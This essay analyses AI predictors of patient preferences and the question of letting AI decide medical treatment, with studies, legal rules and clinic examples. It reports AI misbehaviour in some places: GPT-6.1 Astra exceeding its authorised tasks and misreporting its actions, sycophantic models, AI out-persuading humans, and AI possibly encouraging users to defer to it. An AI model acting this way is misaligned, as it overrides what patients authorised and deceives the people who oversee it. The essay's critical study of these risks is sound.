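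Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but the results table shows that its recommendation matched the choice they had already made in only 56 (75%). In the other nine cases of agreement, participants had chosen the opposite and then accepted the agent's answer. The table also shows that a much cruder method, giving everyone the most common answer in each scenario, would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, although it requires knowing the group's answers in advance.

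The researchers ran a small study to learn how people would use such an agent, not to measure its accuracy. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and the researchers put participants' answers into its instructions instead of fine-tuning it. Newer models might do better.

Supporters of the P4 have also cited a study by Park and colleagues, in which language models given interviews with people predicted their survey answers with a reported accuracy of about 85%. That figure is relative to how often the same people gave the same answers two weeks later. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that these models had the whole interview available when predicting answers, and expects a model fine-tuned on years of emails to do worse.

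### Four uses for someone who can still decide

A competent person can choose a predictor himself, so nobody has to impose it on him. But his doctor can also just ask him what he wants. How much a predictor adds therefore depends on what he wants it to do. He could use it:

- to check his own thinking
- to act for him later, if he loses the capacity to decide
- to stand in for him while he is competent but exhausted
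- to choose for him now, although he is rested and able to choose

Checking his own thinking is the least risky of these, because he keeps the final say. Funer and Hempeler suggest showing people a prediction while they plan their future care, so that they can accept, change or reject it. If the man of 68 leans towards surgery and the program predicts he would choose surveillance, he can ask himself why they differ. Perhaps the prediction reflects a dislike of hospitals that he was ignoring, or perhaps he has changed.

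The danger is that the prediction changes his mind without giving him a good reason. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". The nine people who reversed their choices may have recognised their own values in the agent's reasons, or they may have given way to a fluent argument. Asking them again a week later, without the agent, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

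Using the predictor as a full delegate is the hardest use to justify. The man asks his urologist to choose mainly because she may judge better than he does. A program that predicts his choice doesn't have this advantage, because a perfect prediction would repeat his mistakes. If he would refuse surgery because he wrongly expects incontinence to ruin his life, an accurate prediction will also be refusal.

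The program might still spare the man the work of choosing and some of the blame. In a study by Botti and colleagues, students felt less bad when doctors made the decision for them, but nobody knows whether people would get the same relief from a program trained on their own emails. Its choice might feel too much like their own. The man would also normally have to consent to the treatment the program picked, so in practice he would be deferring to its advice.

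### Asking the man or predicting his answer

If the right treatment is whichever one the patient would choose, no prediction can be more accurate than asking him, because his answer determines which treatment is right.

A predictor can do better than the patient only if the standard is something other than what he would actually choose at the time. Suppose the right treatment is the one that fits his *settled values*, meaning what he would choose when rested, informed and given time to think. He may depart from these when frightened or in pain. The predictor then helps if it gets his settled values wrong less often than he departs from them.

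Suppose there are only two treatments, and the predictor gets his settled choice wrong in 25 of 100 decisions. Suppose his own answer departs from his settled values in 10 of 100 decisions when he is rested and in 35 of 100 when he is exhausted. These figures are invented, although Sim and colleagues' agent wrongly predicted about a quarter of participants' choices.

| Standard and situation | Wrong answers if his doctor asks him | Wrong answers if she follows the predictor |
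|---|---|---|
| What he chooses now | 0 in 100 | 25 in 100 |
| His settled values, when he is rested | 10 in 100 | 25 in 100 |
| His settled values, when he is exhausted | 35 in 100 | 25 in 100 |

The predictor is more accurate than the patient only when he is exhausted. Even then, his doctor could make fewer mistakes by using the prediction to check his answer than by simply following it. She could ask him first and, if his answer differed from the prediction, let him rest and ask again. If his mistakes and the predictor's are unrelated, they would disagree in about 43 of 100 decisions, and his rested answer would be wrong in about 4 of those. In about 9 other decisions, he and the predictor would agree on the wrong treatment, so she would not ask again. The total would be about 13 wrong answers, compared with 25 from following the predictor alone.

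But she could do even better without a predictor by letting him sleep and asking him again every time, which would leave only 10 wrong answers. So the case for letting a predictor stand in for him is strongest when a decision can't wait until he has recovered. Decisions about early prostate cancer usually can wait, but a decision about a complication in the middle of the night might not. Even then, he would need to be able to refuse the predictor's choice, unless he had bound himself in advance with something like a Ulysses contract.

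It would also be hard to find out how often a predictor gets someone's settled values wrong. Earp and colleagues admit that nobody can know for certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Testing the predictor is easier with a competent person, who can have it record a prediction, make the decision himself and compare the two. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said that her confidence in the agent would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it. But a predictor that is accurate about ordinary decisions may not be accurate about the rare and frightening one that a person most wants to hand over.

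### When the prediction is "let someone else decide"

The 68-year-old man doesn't want to choose, so the most accurate prediction may be that he would tell his urologist to decide. That prediction, though correct, doesn't help him if he has asked the program to choose for him.

Earp and colleagues partly allow for this, because their P4 would also predict how a person wants others to make decisions for him, including how far to involve his family. Its users should therefore ask it two separate questions:

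- Whom would he want to make this decision?
- Which treatment would he pick if he had to choose?

If the first answer is "my urologist", they should ask her and ignore the second answer, because following it would override the predicted preference for her to decide.

The second question may have no answer, because someone who has always avoided medical decisions may never have formed a view about incontinence or radiotherapy. A language model would probably still predict a treatment choice, and the prediction might be worded as confidently as one for a man who had written about the subject for years.

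The problem could be common among patients who can't decide, since most patients in the HELP and SUPPORT studies would have let their family and doctor override their stated wishes about resuscitation. But many people who want their family to decide may assume that their family knows what they want. Earp and colleagues cite research by Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after hearing that surrogates often don't know what patients want. A predictor that relied on what people said before they learned this might leave the decision to the family too often.

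### Whether a correct prediction respects autonomy

Some critics object to predicting a person's wishes from facts that they would not treat as reasons. A devout Catholic woman, for example, may want her religion, but not her age, to guide her treatment. These critics argue that if a PPP uses both, it decides for her on grounds she rejects.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that the PPP uses her age as evidence of what she would choose, not as a reason for choosing it. They imagine a game show in which a couple win a million dollars if the wife correctly guesses every treatment her husband would want. He would surely want her to use any evidence that made her guesses more accurate. They accept that a patient's opposition to the PPP would be a reason not to use it on him, but they don't think using it would violate his autonomy.

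The game show example is a good answer to the claim that statistical evidence is insulting in itself. It is less convincing as an argument that only the result matters, because the rules of the game already make the result all that matters there. A hospital patient might also care whether someone who loves him has thought about what he would want.

In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni (2024) objects that giving a patient the "right" treatment is not enough to respect the patient's autonomy. He thinks a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could still be worth developing for other reasons, such as honouring the patient's individual identity and making things easier for surrogates.

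According to Marchegiani, Earp and colleagues accept that autonomy involves more than the right outcome, but reply that a P4 draws on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour. Annoni was not persuaded, because he thinks the deciding question is whether the patient expressed the preference through "some specific act of self-determination". A man who writes an email complaining about hospitals, for example, shows an attitude but isn't making a decision about his treatment.

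Someone who appoints a predictor as his proxy can meet much of this objection, because appointing it is an act of self-determination. But he has authorised the program without choosing any particular treatment, like a patient who signs a consent form without reading it. If his doctors later withhold a feeding tube because the program predicts he would refuse it, he has not refused the tube himself, but only decided that they should follow the program's predictions.

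### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) is unnecessary if the patient's emails, messages and other records show what he would want, and unhelpful if they don't. She gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed.

Suppose that a month earlier Alice told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but fine-tuning strips out the context that shows how recent the conversation was and whether she was serious. Her family could learn both by reading the conversation.

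If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, based on general patterns in the text it was first trained on. That answer would reflect what other people tend to think, as the PPP's predictions do, but would appear to represent Alice's own views.

Mixed evidence is more likely, and possibly more dangerous. Suppose Alice's messages spent years repeating her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin, but she recently wrote to a friend that she was losing her faith. A model fine-tuned on her messages would probably follow the older ones, because they far outnumber the newer ones.

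Marchegiani would use AI to search Alice's writing instead of predicting her choice. The proposed *patient preference retriever* would find what Alice had written for and against life support, and show each passage with its date and source. Her family and doctors would then weigh what it found. The search could expose Alice's secrets or her friends', and her family would still face the hard decision that a predictor was supposed to ease.

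The dilemma omits people who have left many weak clues about their preferences but no clear statement. A man might never have mentioned surveillance but have a long record of hating to wait for test results, selling shares at the first bad news and having moles removed just in case. A model might combine these clues better than a relative reading through a list of quotations. But as Marchegiani points out, nobody could tell whether the model's answer came from those clues or from general patterns in other people's writing.

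Her argument is stronger against using a P4 for someone who can still decide, because he can tell people what he wants. But her retriever would suit him better than it suits Alice. He could search his own messages in private, see what he said when his brother was ill, and decide whether he still agrees.

### Planning ahead and naming a program

Funer and Hempeler want developers to put more effort into helping people plan their care while they are still competent. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they regard an advance directive as a deliberate act that authorises others to carry out the person's wishes, as well as good evidence of what the person would choose. Doctors should therefore follow explicit instructions first. If there are none, they should turn to presumed wishes, which include even very accurate predictions of what the patient would choose. If nobody knows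 the patient's wishes, they should consider the patient's best interests.

They don't oppose predictors, and they admit that efforts to promote advance planning have had mixed results. Many people never write a directive, and those who do can't foresee every situation. Prediction and advance planning may also overlap. One of Sim and colleagues' participants felt that she hadn't been training the agent so much as it had been training her to plan her care properly. Even if nobody ever used her agent's predictions, she would have thought about resuscitation in five different situations.

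A directive could also name the predictor. Earp and colleagues suggest asking people in advance whether they want a P4 at all, which information it may use, and how much weight its predictions should have compared with their relatives' views. Funer and Hempeler describe another proposal, which would let an accurate algorithm decide instead of the family whenever a patient has no legally authorised surrogate. That would give the algorithm a weaker basis for deciding, because the patient might never have chosen it.

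Some of Sim and colleagues' participants liked the idea of an AI proxy. Six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them. One preferred the AI to relatives who would want to keep her alive whatever happened, and another hoped it would spare her children guilt. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death but that he told the doctor the wrong thing in the panic of her last hours. Others wanted a human to witness the process or approve the final decision.

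Larger surveys suggest that more people would want a predictor to advise their family than to overrule it. In a survey of 1,169 people by Wendler and colleagues, 78.9% said they would want a patient preference predictor used if an accident left them unable to decide, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025). Most of those in favour wanted it to advise their family, and only 7% of all respondents wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected.

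Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 German hospital doctors in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*. When asked about the risks of predicting preferences with AI, 146 mentioned dehumanising the decision, and 55 feared that doctors would rely on the predictions too much. But 122 thought AI could speed decisions up. Speed matters most in emergencies. *Patient preference predictors revisited* discusses using such models after severe brain injuries, when doctors may have little time to find out what a patient would want.

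The man of 68 could write a directive that gives a predictor a limited role. For example, it might tell his doctors to consult the program only about resuscitation and feeding tubes, and to ask his daughter instead when the prediction's estimated chance of being right is below 80%. That estimate would have to come from testing, because language models can sound confident whether or not they have good evidence. He should also let his daughter overrule the program, since he can't dismiss it once he loses capacity.

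## Does it matter that the one who decides is an AI?

A predictor estimates the choice the man of 68 would have made. He could instead describe his case to an AI system and tell it to pick the treatment it judges best for him. The AI would then be doing the job he offered his urologist, so it should be compared with her and with his daughter.

| | Urologist | Daughter | AI system today |
|---|---|---|---|
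| Loyalty | A professional duty to put his interests first, though she may favour surgery because she performs it | Affection, but her own stake in how long he lives | No duty of its own, and a developer that has to make money |
| Answering for mistakes | He can sue her or complain to her regulator | She has to face him and the rest of the family | He can't sue or punish it, but may be able to sue its developer |
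| Knowledge of his values | A few appointments | A lifetime | Whatever he tells it, for as many hours as he likes |
| Keeping to what he asked | Law and professional habit restrain her | She knows him, and wants to avoid a quarrel | Depends on its training and on which tools it can use |
| Taking the decision back | He has to tell her | He has to tell her, and may hurt her | He closes the program, unless it has already acted |

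### Loyalty

A company could owe him the duty of loyalty that its program can't. In 2016 the American law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's sensitive information as *information fiduciaries*, with a duty not to use it against them. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors also owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit when users lose. This conflict is a good reason for strict rules, such as a ban on clinics paying developers to have an AI recommend their treatments. Doctors need similar rules about payments.

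An AI can also fail the man by telling him what he wants to hear. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which several language models gave more *sycophantic* advice than ordinary people did, meaning the models were more likely to flatter and agree. If he mentions that he has always hated hospitals, a sycophantic model may choose surveillance because he seems to want it. He would then be following his own preference while believing that something wiser had decided. He can test for this by describing his case twice, hinting at a different preference each time.

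Better training and better law could therefore remove most of the difference in loyalty. The AI still wouldn't care about him as his daughter does, but he doesn't require that of his urologist either.

### Answering for mistakes

Responsibility for an AI's mistakes is harder to assign, especially when several programs work together. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) discusses networks of AI agents that divide up a patient's care. One agent's output becomes the next one's input, so errors can build up. If one misread the man's scan and another then chose surgery, he might not be able to find out which had gone wrong.

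The law can deal with this by making one company liable for the whole network. An EU directive from 2024 already treats software as a product, so a developer may have to compensate people for harm caused by a defect even if nobody was negligent. But if a program weighs the risks sensibly and still chooses the operation that leaves the patient incontinent, he would have no claim, just as he would have none against a careful urologist.

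People want more than compensation after a mistake. The urologist would see him at his next appointment and have to explain her choice. If she had been careless, she could apologise or lose her licence. An AI can produce an apology, but today's systems have no career to lose, and nobody has shown that they can feel regret. This looks like a difference of principle, at least for current AI systems. It matters a great deal if he wants a delegate to share the responsibility, but much less if he only wants a good choice.

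### Knowing what he values

Some patients resist medical AI because they fear it will neglect their individual circumstances. But an AI could learn more about the man's circumstances than his urologist has time to. He can talk to it at night over several weeks, including about things he might not tell his daughter, such as his sex life.

*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) adds that patients often hold back questions they consider trivial because they don't want to waste a doctor's time. It also suggests that a language model could help patients make vague values more precise. The man might begin by saying he wants "quality of life" and discover, after some questions, that he could live with erection problems but not with wearing pads.

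His daughter still knows things he would never think to mention, such as how he behaved the last time he was ill. But she could tell the AI about them if he agreed, so this is a difference in information, not in principle.

### Keeping to what he asked

When the man tells an AI to choose among three treatments, he hasn't asked it to book the operation or send his records to another hospital. Human delegates sometimes go too far as well. In *Mohr v. Williams*, a 1905 American case, a woman had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on it instead. The court held that he needed her consent for this, however skilful the operation was.

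Developers haven't yet made AI agents reliable in this respect. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Inaccurate disclosure also weakens answerability, because the man can't object to an action he doesn't know about.

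OpenAI had also been trying to stop its models from giving up too early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing tasks, and that Jain found it hard to balance persistence with staying within limits. Anyone who decides for someone else faces this problem. If the urologist asked the man about each small choice, she would spare him little of the deciding, but if she never asked, she might do something he hadn't agreed to. Doctors have training, custom and a long line of court cases to guide them.

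The difference is a design problem that hasn't been solved. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause and to keep using the same underlying model, training it further by rewarding the right behaviour. A simpler remedy for now is for the man to use a program that has no access to his email, his records or the hospital's booking system, so that it can only tell him its choice.

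### Taking the decision back

The AI has an advantage here because the man can dismiss it at any hour without hurting anyone's feelings. A patient who has lost faith in his surgeon may go ahead with an operation because he is embarrassed to say so.

Speed can cancel out this advantage, since an agent with access to a booking system can act within seconds. A required delay between choosing and acting would solve that, but habit is harder to prevent through design. Researchers found that some of the heaviest users of one AI system kept returning to it after saying they meant to act independently. Such people find it hard to stay away from the program, even though closing it is easy. The developer may also change the model from one month to the next, so the man could be relying on a different model from the one he chose. That makes Kuflik's periodic reviews especially useful here.

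### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about 45 possible uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each person considered one use from each area, which gave 2,601 answers. One question was how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

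| Area | None of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|
| All nine areas together | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |

For medicine and physical health, 10.4% wanted the AI to do everything. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an AI together.

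Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or keeps the final say. One participant wanted an AI to act "autonomously" but also wanted to "approve and review major changes". But of the written answers they could classify, only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person. 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, and 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself; some asked for both.

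The 8.8% probably understates how many people want the final say. The question was how the AI should do the task, not who should have authority over it. People may have taken their own authority for granted, like the Parkinson's patients who assumed that no treatment would go ahead without their consent. But the survey doesn't establish that most people want a human to have the final say. The tasks were also imaginary, and more than half of the participants used language models every day.

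### What people do

People's behaviour suggests that many readily follow an AI's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial of 2,302 people, in which 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the figure at 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. Following the advice didn't improve people's well-being. These people still made the choice themselves, so they hadn't delegated it. Some may not have been deferring either, because the advice may have matched what they already thought.

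Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more troubling cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The conversations took place in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read and classify them. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three risks:

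- The user might come to believe something false.
- The user might adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own.
- The user might hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But at least a moderate risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software.

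In the third category, people repeatedly asked what to do or say and then seemed to use the answer unchanged. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm of this kind in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it. One summary includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition".

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, but the share was well below average where users had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues warn that training an AI on such ratings could reward it for taking over people's decisions, but they acknowledge that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

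The rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but "mild" and "moderate" are only one level apart, and the 5% figure depends on the boundary between them. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they usually couldn't tell what the person did next. The data come from one company's users, and a thumbs-up applied to a whole conversation.

The study also can't show whether an AI is a worse delegate than a human, because nobody has rated a million conversations with people's doctors or daughters in the same way. Sharma and colleagues say that a doctor's position creates the same potential for harm, and that deferring isn't bad in itself. Their method might well flag the man's request as a risk even if he had thought about it for a month.

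### When the AI has encouraged the wish to defer

The man's request deserves less weight if the AI talked him into it, as it would if a person had. In *Re T*, an English case from 1992, a pregnant woman who had been in a car crash refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that her refusal didn't bind the doctors, partly because her mother's influence had overborne her will.

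AI systems may be unusually good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Champion debaters who had prepared in advance moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and an AI by about 21p.

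The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. People were also bad at noticing false claims, and their suspicion that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate.

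None of this shows that an AI can make someone want to hand over a medical decision. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade, and they studied strangers discussing politics and charity. They point out that people may respond differently to someone they know, such as their doctor. The AI's effect on people's political views also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later.

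For a patient, though, the feeling may fade too late. An AI could persuade the man to leave everything to it, and he could have surgery three weeks later, before the feeling wears off. A developer paid for each decision the AI makes would have a reason to encourage him to leave decisions to it, but the AI could also encourage him without anyone planning it, just by always sounding sure.

Asking the AI for its reasons may not protect him much. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that people followed moral advice as readily without reasons as with them, even when they believed it came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. However, *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. Both findings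 can be true, because people given a bad reason have something to object to, unlike people given only a verdict.

A better protection is to keep the AI out of the choice of who decides. Someone else, such as a nurse, could ask the man a week later whether he still wants the AI to decide and what made him want it. The AI's developer should also keep it from recommending itself for the job.

### Two European rules on automated decisions

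Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A machine's choice of cancer treatment would almost certainly qualify. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent. Decisions based on health data generally need explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

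So if a clinic in the EU offered to let an AI choose, the man could agree, but the clinic would still have to let him get a human to intervene, give his own point of view and contest the decision. He could also withdraw his consent, which the GDPR requires to be as easy as giving it. He can leave these protections unused but can't sign them away, like the right that Feinberg thought people could waive but not relinquish. Britain now has its own version of Article 22, with similar rules for decisions that use health data.

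A clinic can't necessarily escape Article 22 by having a doctor sign off on whatever the AI picks. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company that calculated people's credit scores for banks. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply if a urologist approved every one of an AI's choices without considering them.

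Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply yet, will require developers of high-risk AI systems, including many kinds of medical software, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. This is a real danger. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI without making their decisions more accurate.

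Article 22 lets the man decide whether to ask for a human, while Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to step in whether or not he wants one. Neither requires a person to approve each choice in advance, so both leave room for an AI to choose while someone can stop it. A general chatbot that he consults at home may fall outside Article 14 if its developer doesn't offer it for medical use.

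Oversight could also give the decision to someone he didn't choose. Suppose the AI picks surveillance and the overseeing urologist prefers surgery. If the AI has missed a test result, she should correct the error. But if she only weighs the risks differently, reversing the choice would replace the judgement he asked for with her own, so she should take the disagreement back to him.

### The case for treating an AI like any other delegate

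The man delegates because someone else may choose better than he would. If an AI does choose better, that reason applies to it as much as to a person. Most complaints about AI also apply to people. Surgeons have financial interests, doctors' decisions can reflect bias, relatives put pressure on patients, and an exhausted doctor may misjudge what a patient cares about. It would be unfair to compare an AI at its worst with an ideal doctor.

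His authority over his own treatment supports the same conclusion. The judges in *Re T* said that a competent adult's right to choose doesn't depend on having rational reasons, or any reasons at all. He could toss a coin between surgery and radiotherapy and consent to the result. If he may do that, it is hard to see why he may not follow a program's choice based on his case. Letting him delegate only to a human overrides part of his choice. Using an AI may also be easier on his family, since his daughter wouldn't have to live with having chosen the operation.

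Allen and colleagues go further and argue that relying on an AI can be part of deciding for oneself. They point out that nobody buys a house after one conversation with an estate agent. People ask relatives, consult websites and hire a lawyer, and they still make the decision themselves. A patient could use a language model in the same way, in four stages:

1. The doctor discusses the patient's goals and introduces the program.
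2. The patient talks to it at home, for as long as he likes, about the options and what matters to him.
3. The program writes a report on his questions, his concerns and anything he seems not to have understood.
4. The doctor reads the report, discusses the gaps with him and asks for his consent.

This proposal does not test a working system, and it supports using an AI as a helper more directly than as a decider. But the two uses work well together. After several evenings with the program, the man might find that he can choose after all. If he still wants it to decide, he will know much better what he is handing over, and his urologist will have a record of what he cares about.

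The case for letting an AI decide is strongest when the AI has done well in tests on decisions like the patient's, can't act on its choice, and has no part in persuading him to use it. A patient who wants his delegate to share the responsibility should ask a person instead. Otherwise, the urologist can treat the AI's choice much as she would treat the daughter's. If it picks surgery and she thinks surveillance would suit him better, she should tell him why before he signs the consent form.

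## Can many private waivers harm people who waived nothing?

When the man of 68 lets his urologist or an AI choose his treatment, he hardly affects the next patient. If nine patients in ten did the same, the clinic might stop setting aside time for people who want to choose. Each patient may have been entitled to hand over his own decision, but together they may have deprived others of a chance to choose that those others never agreed to give up.

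A single patient's waiver can also harm others, for example by leaving relatives unaware of a genetic risk. But when the harm comes from many waivers combined, no one person does enough of it to have much reason not to waive.

Widespread waivers could harm other people in three ways. Deciding for oneself could become difficult or impossible. Human experts could lose the skill that makes them a real alternative to a machine. Institutions that no longer depend on people could lose their reason to answer to them.

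### When the law forbids a waiver to protect other people

The law already forbids some voluntary deals for the sake of people outside them. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three ways to protect something a person is entitled to, such as a house:

- Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the house must buy it at a price the owner accepts.
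- Under a *liability rule*, someone can take it without the owner's agreement by paying a price that the state sets, as a government does when it needs the land for a road.
- Under an *inalienability rule*, the law forbids the sale in some or all circumstances, even if buyer and seller both want it.

Mill and Kuflik objected to permanent waivers because of their effect on the person who makes them. Calabresi and Melamed also consider the harm to third parties. In their example, Taney wants to sell his land to Chase, a polluter, and the sale would lower the value of land owned by Taney's neighbour, Marshall. Marshall could pay Taney not to sell, but there are many neighbours like Marshall, and each would hope the others would pay. The state could tax the sale by an amount equal to the harm it does. If the tax would be too high for anyone to pay, it makes more sense to forbid the sale.

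Calabresi and Melamed also count the distress of people who can't bear to see someone else sell himself into slavery. Such distress is a poor reason to restrict patients. Many people may dislike seeing a patient obey a computer, but if their dislike were enough to justify stopping him, his authority over his own treatment would depend on other people's tastes. A patient has a better complaint if he can no longer get a proper consultation because so many others have waived theirs.

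American labour law protects third parties by restricting waivers in one farm visa programme. Farms can hire foreign workers on temporary H-2A visas, and the regulation in FindLaw's *Waiver of rights prohibited* voids almost any agreement in which such a worker waives his rights under the programme. One exception is for settling private lawsuits. The rule protects the worker from pressure, but it also fits a condition in the immigration statute, quoted by the labour-law blog OnLabor, that the government may allow these visas only if the hiring "will not adversely affect the wages and working conditions" of Americans in similar jobs. If foreign workers could sign away their rights, farms would have a reason to prefer them, and American workers who had signed nothing might have to accept worse terms.

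### A clinic where most patients delegate

Suppose that a prostate clinic sees 100 men a week, that a man who wants to choose his own treatment needs 45 minutes with a doctor, and that a man who leaves the choice to the doctor needs 15.

| | 20% delegate | 90% delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Men who delegate | 20 | 90 |
| Men who choose for themselves | 80 | 10 |
| Doctors' time needed each week | 65 hours | 30 hours |
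| Average time per man | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |

Other people's waivers can help those who waive nothing. The rise in delegation frees 35 hours a week. If the clinic kept all its doctors and gave the spare time to the ten men who still want to choose, each could have more than four hours.

Problems start if the manager cuts the doctors' hours to 30 and books every man for the average time. This worked well enough when only 20% delegated and the average was 39 minutes. A man who chose for himself ran 6 minutes over, and a man who delegated finished 24 minutes early, which made up for four overruns. When 90% delegate, the average falls to 18 minutes. A man who chooses then runs 27 minutes over, and each man who delegates finishes only 3 minutes early, so the doctor needs nine quick appointments to catch up. She may hurry the man who wants to choose, or suggest that he let her decide like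 everyone else.

Fixed costs make this worse. Suppose a specialist nurse who helps men compare treatments costs £1,600 a week. That is £20 per man if 80 choose for themselves, but £160 if only ten do. If the manager cuts her post, some of the ten may give up and delegate, making it even harder to justify paying for help for the others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar process in culture, in which avoiding AI becomes harder as more people use it to communicate and entertain themselves, until there may be no practical way to avoid it.

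The clinic example depends on delegation being quick. If the urologist first finds out what matters to each man, as Davies and Parker want, a man who delegates might need 40 minutes. The average would fall only from 44 minutes to 40.5, and the ten would hardly notice. Delegation is therefore much less of a threat to other patients when it is done carefully. An AI that patients consult at home could be the biggest threat, because it might use almost none of the doctors' time.

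### Whether doctors lose their skill

When a patient leaves a decision to his urologist, she gets practice at making such decisions. If patients or doctors leave them to AI instead, she gets less practice, and her judgement may be worse when another patient wants it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one cancer or adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

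Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after it was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

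| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the effect remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who had got used to the AI became less motivated and focused without it.

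But the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more people from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, thought tired or hurried doctors might explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits.

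In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could greatly affect what they found. She also notes that the overall detection rate without AI, 25.7%, was well below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors. The centres with the best rates beforehand had the largest falls, which may partly be because chance had raised their earlier rates. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of these.

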